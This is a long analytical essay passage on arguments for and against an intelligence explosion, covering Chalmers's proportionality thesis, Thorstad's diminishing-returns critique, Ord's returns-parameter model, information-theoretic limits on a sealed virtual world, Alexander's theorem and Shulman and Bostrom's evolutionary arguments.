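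Chalmers thinks that designers who are 10% more capable would make all sorts of breakthroughs, and that the next gain would be well over 10%. For example, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

He also considers that designers might get stuck, like a climber on a small hill who can't go higher without first going down. He thinks this is less likely when there are a huge number of ways to vary a design. An intelligent designer can also see a promising kind of mind that is quite different from existing ones and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping". Natural selection can't do this, because every intermediate form has to survive.

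### The version without intelligence

Chalmers's alternative argument replaces intelligence with a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Its formal version shows exactly what the proportionality thesis has to supply. Let *G*(*x*) be system *x*'s score for the capacity, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest score of any system that *x* is able to create. *G* is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

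- People can create a system with a higher *G* than their own.
- Among the systems that follow, *G*′ rises at least in proportion to *G*, so a system with twice the score can create systems with at least twice the score.

Let δ be the ratio between the first machine's score and the human score. People created that machine, and it scores δ times as high as they do, so it can create a system that scores at least δ times as high as itself. After *n* generations, the score is at least δⁿ times the human score.

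People may not care about *G* for its own sake, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, *H*, which must reach any given level once *G* is high enough. If *G* grows 10% per generation and must rise a thousandfold for *H* to rise a hundredfold, that rise in *H* takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in *G*.

This condition is very weak, and it allows *H* to lag far behind *G*. Suppose *H* is the base-10 logarithm of *G*, and *G* starts at 10 and grows 10% per generation. After 49 generations, programming ability (*G*) would have risen about a hundredfold, but the capacity people cared about (*H*) would only have tripled. For *H* to rise a hundredfold, *G* would have to reach 10¹⁰⁰, which would take nearly 2,400 generations.

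Chalmers accepts that such correlations are an open question, and he thinks scientific ability is more likely to explode than happiness. However, *H* needn't rise in the designers themselves, since better designers who are no happier might still be better at creating happy systems.

### McDermott, Bringsjord and the superteacher

Drew McDermott objected that the induction is unsound, because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this by requiring every generation to gain at least δ. That makes the argument valid, but it doesn't show that any real series of machines would satisfy the definition. If the gains halve with each generation, as in the table, the second premise is false.

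McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI extends without limit. Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which takes a small extension. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

McDermott based part of his case on complexity theory. He counted a method as extendible only if the improved programs could quickly solve every problem of a given size in a very hard class. He argued that no method meets this requirement if P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution). Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an explosion requires only programs that vastly outperform people, and McDermott agreed.

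Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, because a system no more powerful than a Turing machine can never create one that computes things Turing machines can't. Chalmers's main answer, that ordinary computers can vary enormously in intelligence, is enough to defeat this objection. He adds that the mathematical result covers only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no algorithm captures, a machine that can handle physical materials might build a device that uses them.

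Bringsjord also held that people are already above the level of Turing machines and that AI can't reach that level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe the first claim. Even if it were true, he argues, engineers might still copy whatever process the brain uses. He gives Penrose the same reply. The issue doesn't arise in Hutter's scenario, because Hutter assumes everything in nature is computable.

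A teacher in a Berkeley audience gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone people have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

Nobody expects this to happen, so the parody is a useful test of the original argument. Chalmers doubts that people can teach a superteacher at all, or that a teacher who is 10% better can make her pupils 10% better at teaching. He also thinks the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. AI designers can replace the hardware, which teachers can't do with their pupils' brains. But this difference matters less if the inhabitants of a virtual world have to improve their software on fixed hardware, which would limit their capacity too.

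### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the dispute more quantitative by asking about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve minds. He took human evolution as evidence that returns don't fall steeply, since the step from human ancestors to modern humans didn't require vastly more natural selection than earlier steps. But natural selection did not get better at producing improvements along the way, so this is evidence about how hard improvements are to find, not about whether better minds find them faster.

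The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given strong enough evidence for sustained fast growth. He points out that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, Turing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were available, so skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later.

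Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Chalmers could switch to the version with *G* and let *G* be design ability. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. This seems right, because the example shows that a good designer can make something remarkable, but not that a designer can make a better designer, which the induction requires.

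Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and money. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the problems themselves are harder.

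He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

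Part of this evidence depends on the scale used. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. If one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead, the same linear progress becomes exponential. Thorstad asks defenders to name a measure that grows exponentially, and these odds are one. But they would also have to show that better odds at chess, or at anything else, make a system proportionately better at designing its successor.

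### The returns parameter

Harder problems and better researchers pull in opposite directions, so the question is which effect is larger. Ord sets out a model that economists use for this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and δ now the productivity of each researcher. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is higher when ideas get harder to find faster. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The equation becomes

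d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + λ − β.

This *r* is the returns parameter, and its threshold is 1. Above 1, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer. (Some economists quote the ratio λ/β instead, which has the same threshold.)

The table shows what happens when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

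| β | *r* | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 times | 3.3 years | 16 days |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 times | 75 years | 23 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but in the first row progress accelerates anyway. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper raised this objection, pointing out that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth once AI can replace most human labour, even with strongly diminishing returns. Another commenter answered that Thorstad never calls diminishing returns decisive. He lists them as one of five reasons for doubt, then asks for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

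Thorstad's own figure for semiconductors is on the favourable side of the threshold. If research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years while chips doubled every two years, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If λ = 1, that makes β about 0.19 and *r* about 1.8. If each doubling of computing power had also doubled the number of researchers, chip design would have accelerated sharply.

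This also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who calculates the rate of AI improvement by dividing the effort put in by the difficulty of each unit of improvement. Bostrom assumed that chips had improved at a steady exponential rate with constant effort, which corresponds to *r* = 2. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but correcting this only lowers *r* to about 1.8. His stronger objection is that adding transistors may not add much intelligence. Slow factories would also limit hardware growth, whatever the value of *r*.

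### Better software on fixed hardware

Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible. Since 2025, researchers have debated a similar idea, the "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without new chips. In one model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as Ord describes it, AI systems repeatedly make small changes that let the next generation train and run faster. Eth and Davidson don't suggest this could go on indefinitely.

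The main objection is that research needs not only labour but also computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. In the model, this lowers the effective value of λ. With β = 0.5, progress accelerates at λ = 1, but if a shortage of computing power reduced λ to 0.4, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last.

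Thorstad similarly argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A commenter on Harris's summary replies that the inputs to AI research can partly replace one another. Researchers who are short of data, for example, can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. The dispute is therefore about how far labour can replace computing power, and a model can't settle it by assuming an answer.

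*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, argues that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many sectors whose research helps one another. In their model, automation offsets diminishing returns within a sector and also increases how much each sector's research helps the others. The sectors together could then grow explosively even if software alone could not.

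But *A* in these models is efficiency, and Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency is a "labour explosion". The same hardware runs more researchers, or faster ones, but they need not be more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on intelligence. The difference is still crucial to Hutter's question, because an efficiency explosion may be another way to produce a speed explosion.

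Progress that explodes by outside clocks can slow down by the inhabitants' own clocks. Suppose the inhabitants use each gain in efficiency to run the same researchers, and everything around them, faster. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 29% less time than the last by outside clocks. By the inhabitants' clocks it takes 41% more, because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers stays the same. If the inhabitants ran more researchers instead, progress would accelerate by both clocks.

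### How long each generation takes

Equations like Ord's treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it makes a great difference. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. In the continuous model, it becomes infinite after six months. If instead each generation takes a year and adds *A*², the yearly values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. *A* still grows extraordinarily fast, but it is finite at every date.

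Ord proves that a singularity in the strict sense requires the generation times to add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains to add up to infinity. The gains can shrink, like those in the last column of the first table, as long as their sum is still infinite. But if there is any minimum time for a generation, no rate of improvement can produce such a singularity.

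He thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI agent can revise the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new way of printing chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that AI progress would first accelerate as machines took over the research, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off. A few months of rising growth rates would therefore not be evidence of a coming singularity. Even if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, *A* would never become infinite.

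Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require a singularity in this sense. With constant 10% gains and three months per generation, a hundredfold rise takes about twelve years, well within his "decades". A minimum generation time threatens his conclusion much less than shrinking gains do.

### Evidence from AI research so far

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. In experiments, systems had made modest gains for one or two cycles, and then the gains had levelled off. Ord would expect this where a system can revise only part of itself. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning the tools around a fixed model might improve a little but would probably soon stop. So a plateau in such an experiment doesn't show that gains would shrink as quickly if AI could also redesign the model.

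AI already contributes to its own development. Ord mentions systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve existing ones. These examples show that AI can do parts of the work, but not that the improved systems were better at designing their successors.

None of this evidence gives a value for *r*. Estimating it would require knowing how much research effort, including AI's, went into each improvement, and whether the improved systems then did more research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for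 the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

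## Whether a sealed world can supply what improvement needs

Inhabitants who know how to design a better mind still need a computer to run it on and something for it to learn from. In Hutter's main scenario, factories in the physical world keep supplying faster chips. If nothing comes in from outside, the inhabitants have only the computing power and learning material that their world began with.

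### The computer underneath

Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual world with fixed computing resources. He expects life there to develop much as it does here, with new inventions, fashions and art. Copying objects and directing artificial evolution would be easier than in the physical world, but building faster computers would be hard or impossible. The society might also change suddenly or collapse, events he calls weak singularities.

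The inhabitants could build only simulated computers, and the host computer would have to carry out every step. Suppose the host needs a million operations to simulate one transistor switching. A program on a computer built from such transistors then takes at least a million times as much work as the same program running directly on the host. If the inhabitants found a way to run programs directly on the host, they would eliminate that extra work, but they could make this gain only once.

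Chalmers also says that the host computer's speed and capacity limit any self-amplification inside the virtual world. He adds that simulating something like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of processing, and that simulating even one brain would take a lot if the simulation had to reproduce its microphysics.

Because uploads take so much computation to run, the first inhabitants could also save a lot of it. An upload that reproduces every neuron probably does much work that has no bearing on thought, and a leaner design might think as well with a fraction of the computation. The inhabitants could also divide the hardware differently. If a million of them have equal shares and all but one stop running, the last one has a million times as much computing power as before, which is about twenty doublings. One mind could therefore grow enormously on fixed hardware, but only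 by taking computing power from the others.

So fixed hardware does put a ceiling on intelligence, but Hutter doesn't estimate how far below that ceiling a society of uploads would start. His verdict needs a further premise, such as steeply diminishing returns to better software. Chalmers says only that an explosion inside a virtual world may be limited, at least while people have little computing power to give it.

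### Minds without brains

Chalmers describes a kind of virtual world that needs less computation, in which one process computes a simple physics and separate processes run the minds. Today's virtual worlds often work this way. A game character's head is empty, and the program that decides what the character does runs elsewhere on the computer.

Inhabitants of such a world who examined their bodies would find no brains. Chalmers expects them to adopt a form of Cartesian dualism, René Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers accepts the philosopher Richard Brown's point that this would hold whether or not the inhabitants were conscious, and suggests calling the view "process dualism". The inhabitants would be right, because one kind of process would produce their thoughts and another would produce their surroundings.

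But they would have no brains to study if they wanted to improve their minds. Human scientists learned much about memory from patients with brain injuries, and early AI researchers took the idea of a neural network from real neurons. People without brains could do neither. They could build computers out of simulated matter and design AI to run on those, but simulating the hardware would again take extra computing power. Chalmers concludes that they would need a way to monitor and reprogram their own processes directly. Human perception and introspection offer nothing like this.

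An inhabitant would learn little at first from reading her own code. An upload's code would be mostly a record of trillions of connections, and it might teach her no more than a complete wiring diagram of the brain would teach a neuroscientist. But she could copy herself, alter the copy, give both the same tests and keep whichever did better. Chalmers likewise expects people to emulate brains first and develop the theory afterwards, because emulations are easy to experiment on. Every experiment uses some of the host's time, however, so a poor society could run only a few.

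### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Some critics think a sealed world lacks contact with the outside, which they consider more basic to intelligence than hardware. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world through senses and muscles. He concludes that a closed system, like the philosophers' brain kept alive in a vat, could never become intelligent. He thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

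Awret's *Introduction* (2012), an overview of the first replies to Chalmers's paper, reports Heylighen's further claims that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly reduce its capacity and that nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. According to Chalmers, Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values could slow an explosion until it levelled off, because values need a rich environment.

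The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn raised related doubts. Greenfield argues that the brain does not work by computation and that understanding and wisdom require consciousness. Nunn argues that information always depends on its context, which makes intelligence harder to define. Chalmers thinks Nunn is worried that AI would lack human culture.

Chalmers replies that his argument never equates intelligence with processing information. He says it still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" in every premise. If bodies and culture matter, engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they can simulate the body and the society along with the brain. He admits that this takes more resources, and he allows an extra century for "embodiment and environmental interactions" in a rough estimate of how long brain emulation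 might take.

Hutter's virtual world meets much of Heylighen's demand. Its first inhabitants are uploads of people who grew up with bodies, families and languages, and they live among others like themselves. If Greenfield were right, her objection would be more damaging, because Hutter assumes that everything in nature is computable. Chalmers can't answer her just by swapping "understanding" for "intelligence", since she denies that a computer could emulate the brain. He needs his separate argument that engineers could build whatever process the brain uses into a machine.

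His reply explains better how intelligence could exist in a simulated world than how it could keep growing there. A simulated sea behaves according to the equations its programmers chose, and a simulated bacterium contains only the biology they knew. The programmers can make the surroundings richer, but this takes computing power away from the minds, so they may have to choose between clever inhabitants and interesting surroundings. It is also unclear whether the inhabitants could learn anything from their surroundings that was not already in the program that generates them.

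### What a closed program can contain

Algorithmic information theory seems to imply that they can't. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the basic rule as

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*.

*K* is again Kolmogorov complexity, and *c* is a constant. If one program prints *x* and another turns *x* into *f*(*x*), joining them gives a program that prints *f*(*x*).

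This is why a closed, deterministic world gains almost no complexity as it runs. If *p* is its program, *s*₀ its starting state and *s*ₜ its state after *t* steps, then

*K*(*s*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*s*₀) + *K*(*t*) + *c*.

Even after 10³⁰ steps, *K*(*t*) is only about a hundred bits. The same reasoning applies to any mind or book in that world. If the state fills 10³¹ bits, two numbers of about 103 bits each are enough to specify where it begins and ends. No inhabitant can therefore ever be more than a few hundred bits more complex, in this sense, than the world was at the start.

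Great skill does not require high complexity, so this may not be a severe limit on intelligence. A complete table of perfect chess moves would be enormous, but a short program could print it, given enough time, so the table has almost no Kolmogorov complexity. A player who had it would never make a mistake. A world that started with a simple program could in principle produce such a player, though the inequality puts no bound on how long that would take.

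What the inhabitants can't do is learn facts about the physical world that their starting data did not already imply. Write *K*(*y*|*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when it has *x* to work from. Then

*K*(*y*|*p*, *s*₀) ≤ *K*(*y*|*s*ₜ) + *K*(*t*) + *c*,

because anyone with *p* and *s*₀ can first compute *s*ₜ and then work from that. Suppose *y* is the genome of a virus that nobody had sequenced when the world was sealed. It has 30,000 letters, each one of four, so listing them takes 60,000 bits. Related viruses in the starting data might shorten the description. But after 10³⁰ steps of research, the inhabitants' whole library could shorten it by only about a hundred bits more, apart from the constant. They could print every possible genome of that length, but they could not tell which one was real.

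A stream of random numbers from outside would remove the limit on complexity, since each random bit can add one bit of it, but it would not help with the virus.

### Alexander's theorem

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves a theorem about idealised agents that create other agents, using a scale of intelligence based on mathematical knowledge. The theorem seems to show that lone designers can only produce successors less intelligent than themselves.

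The scale starts with a program that stops without printing anything, which has level 0. A program that prints only that program has level 1, a program that prints only the level-1 program has level 2, and so on. A program that forever prints programs of levels 0, 1, 2 and up has level ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, so ω + 1 comes next. In general, a program belongs on the scale if everything it prints does, and its level is the smallest ordinal above the levels of everything it prints. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above the levels of all the programs it knows to belong on the scale.

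Suppose a truthful agent, X, creates a truthful agent, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If someone told Y to spend eternity listing programs that belong on the scale, it would produce a certain list.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program *P* that prints the same list. It doesn't have to run *P*.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list belongs on the scale, and hence that *P* does too.
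4. The level of *P* is above everything on the list, which makes it equal to Y's score.
5. X knows a program at that level, so X's own score is higher than Y's.

A descending series of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so no line of truthful agents can continue forever if each creates the next alone, knowing the new agent's code and that it is truthful. Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. His earlier paper *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) concludes that even if an intelligence explosion is possible, advanced AI need not lead to one.

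The theorem depends on a very broad notion of knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever it would list given unlimited time, including everything that follows logically from the rest. X therefore counts as knowing any consequence that Y could ever work out, even one that would take X a trillion years to reach. Alexander accepts that Y might be much faster than X and better at solving problems. The inhabitants of a virtual world would mostly be trying to improve in these ways, so the theorem is compatible with an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense.

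The theorem also requires that X know Y to be truthful. Engineers who train a neural network have a full record of its code, but they can't prove that it would never assert anything false, so they test it and accept some risk. The theorem doesn't apply to a successor made this way, which might score higher than its maker. It doesn't apply to an exact copy either. An agent that knows its own code can print it, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. Relatives of Gödel's incompleteness theorem show that no idealised truthful agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

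Alexander points out another loophole. Two agents who trust each other could each write half of a successor and keep their halves secret. Both could then trust the result, though neither would know all of its code. But if a single ancestor created both parents and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs, the successor must still score below that ancestor. This restriction might apply to a world that began with one programmed mind, but probably not to one that began with thousands of different uploads.

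### Learning from the rules alone

Programs that learn by playing against themselves show that a closed system can improve a great deal. Hutter mentions that programs easily learn perfect tic-tac-toe this way. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules, without seeing any human games. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search looks ahead from those moves and usually finds something better. Training teaches the network to pick the better moves straight away, so the next search starts from a stronger network. After enough rounds, AlphaZero played better than any person.

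Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to pose a puzzle for information theory. The rules and the learning method are both short, so by the inequality above the trained network contains hardly any more information than they do. Yet the network is large, and it would be absurd to say it has learned almost nothing.

They resolve the puzzle by taking into account how much an observer can compute. Someone with unlimited time could deduce perfect chess from the rules, so a book of strategy would tell her nothing new. A player with a few minutes per move could learn a lot from it. To measure what such an observer can learn from data *X*, they consider every program *P* that assigns probabilities to the possible data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

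|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to her.

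A long run of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which might stretch a secret key of 256 bits into a million digits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but an observer with realistic computing power can't tell it from coin tosses without the key. Running a program for a long time can therefore produce something that looks complicated but has nothing to learn.

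Other simple programs produce plenty to learn. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to a few rules about its neighbours. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid and collide with other objects in predictable ways. None of these objects appears in the rules, and an observer who could compute every cell wouldn't need the concept of a glider, but any other observer would benefit from learning the different kinds of object and how they behave.

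The inhabitants of a virtual world are in the second observer's position, unless knowing their world's program changes this. Hutter says that isolated inhabitants who knew the program would not search for a theory of everything, because they would already have one. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, warns that a learner who sees only the output of a financial crisis simulator may have much to learn from it, but that the amount left to learn can fall sharply once the learner has the code.

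The inhabitants of a sealed world would probably still need chemistry, economics and other shortcuts even if they knew the code that runs it, just as a chess player who knows all the rules still has to learn to play well. They could use the code to predict events only if they had enough time to run it. Their computers are part of the world they would have to simulate, so in general they can't simulate the whole world faster than it is already running.

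The mathematics does not yet show how much an observer could learn from a closed world. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. For a trillion bits, the logarithm is only about forty, and they admit that this is very modest compared with what they see in some natural data. They also stress that what an observer learns from data with high epiplexity may not be useful for a particular task.

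AlphaZero had another advantage, because the rules of chess determine who has won. A society that wants better minds needs a comparable test. It can check a proof or time an algorithm without outside help, but may find it much harder to tell whether a new mind is wiser.

### Facts and consequences

What a sealed society can achieve thus depends on whether it needs new facts or only has to work out the consequences of what it already knows. Mathematics is almost entirely the second kind of work, and so is much of algorithm design. Limited hardware could slow this work, and gains might shrink for other reasons, but the society would not run out of consequences to work out. If building better minds mainly requires better algorithms, isolation alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

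Better hardware may depend on new physics, which Hutter lists among the things that would be hard or impossible to discover in a virtual world. Experiments there would reveal the laws of the simulation, including any approximations its programmers had made to save time. The inhabitants might design a chip that passed every simulated test but failed when built in the real world. They could not find the error from inside the simulation, however intelligent they became.

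They could find it if someone outside told them the result of one real test. The message could be short, since even the virus's 60,000-bit genome would take only 60 microseconds to send at a billion bits a second. But they would have to wait for the laboratory to run the test, as they have to wait for factories.

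## Objections to the argument's starting point and importance

Hutter's scenario begins with minds of at least human ability running on a computer. In 2012, some of Chalmers's critics doubted that people would build such minds soon. Others thought an intelligence explosion would matter less than he claimed, or that something would prevent it.

### The symposium on Chalmers's paper

These critics wrote for a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret, the guest editor, recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the idea at a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The 26 contributions filled two special issues. Nine of the writers were academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The rest included an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist.

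Chalmers counted about four articles by firm believers in a singularity in his sense, about eleven by sympathisers, three by mild sceptics and about seven by firm sceptics. He left out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly about consciousness. The four firm believers were Hutter, Schmidhuber, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. Schmidhuber and Tipler argued that an explosion was coming, whereas Hutter mostly asked what it would be like.

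Awret invited many of the contributors and Chalmers classified them himself, so the count is not a poll of experts. It also doesn't measure how well anyone argued. Chalmers thought only three of the seven firm sceptics had dealt with his arguments in detail. Two of those three, McDermott and Bringsjord, mainly attacked the later steps. The third, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, attacked the first premise, that human-level AI will exist within centuries.

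### Complexity and self-knowledge

Chalmers's main argument for this premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would behave much as a person does and so count as AI. Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate the brain's smallest physical processes as closely as they like. He thought the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time Chalmers allowed, and evolution too complex to imitate. He suggested that making an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning.

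Chalmers replied that because brains are noisy, an emulation only has to match the original to within the brain's ordinary fluctuations. It would then do things the person might have done, if not exactly what she would have done. This is a good answer unless thought depends on details smaller than the noise. Chalmers expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for any important structure still missing from the emulated brain, and a third for its body and surroundings. He admitted that these estimates "are not science".

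The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI showed human-level AI was far off, and that nobody could design a mind more intelligent than a human one without complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of human psychology. Chalmers answered that the state of AI in 2012 might count against reaching human-level AI within years or decades, but hardly against reaching it within centuries. To the second objection, he replied that people could copy a brain before understanding it, or use machine learning to reach intelligence by a different route.

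Another critic, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, accused Chalmers of simply extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Brown, who was at the talk Pigliucci criticised, replied in a blog post, *The Singularity, Again*, that the argument does not depend on any such trend. Brown is right, since in 2010 Chalmers wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

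### What human evolution shows

Chalmers's second argument for the premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. We therefore may not be able to tell from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and engineers could not count on similar luck.

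Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them wonders how the coin landed. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from the people who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for the outcome with more people, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

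On the first view, our existence doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. On the second, our existence makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than it seemed before, because so many more planets would have observers like us. No fossil evidence could outweigh a factor that large. By the same reasoning, anyone who thought there was even the slightest chance that infinitely many people like us exist would have to be certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many readers will find such conclusions objectionable, so they also look for evidence that works on the first view.

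Other animals provide some of the evidence about how much luck it takes to evolve intelligence. Observers would find that their own ancestors had become intelligent however unlikely that was, but this doesn't explain why other animals are clever too. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed good memories and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. It's therefore unlikely that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal takes extraordinary luck. The first nervous systems may still have taken such luck, and so may the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

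The timing of evolution is also evidence. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and would probably have stayed habitable for another billion or so, which puts our arrival about 80% of the way through. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* "hard steps" in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable life. Among the planets where all the steps happen in time, the fraction that finish as early as Earth did is about

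0.8^*n*.

This probability is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty and roughly two in ten billion for a hundred. Evolution therefore probably didn't need luck at hundreds of separate points. Two hard steps would rarely fall close together, so probably at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps. We can learn almost nothing from it about how hard each one was, because if we see only the planets that succeeded, a step that normally takes a trillion years looks just like one that takes ten billion. One very hard step between apes and people would be enough to weaken the evolutionary argument.

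Engineers might try to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. (Their figures for single neurons put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution never did, but the reduction might be a factor of 10⁵ or of 10²⁵.

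Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that octopuses are relevant evidence. He still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because one sound argument for the premise is enough and he had more confidence in the argument from emulation.

### The first premise in late 2026

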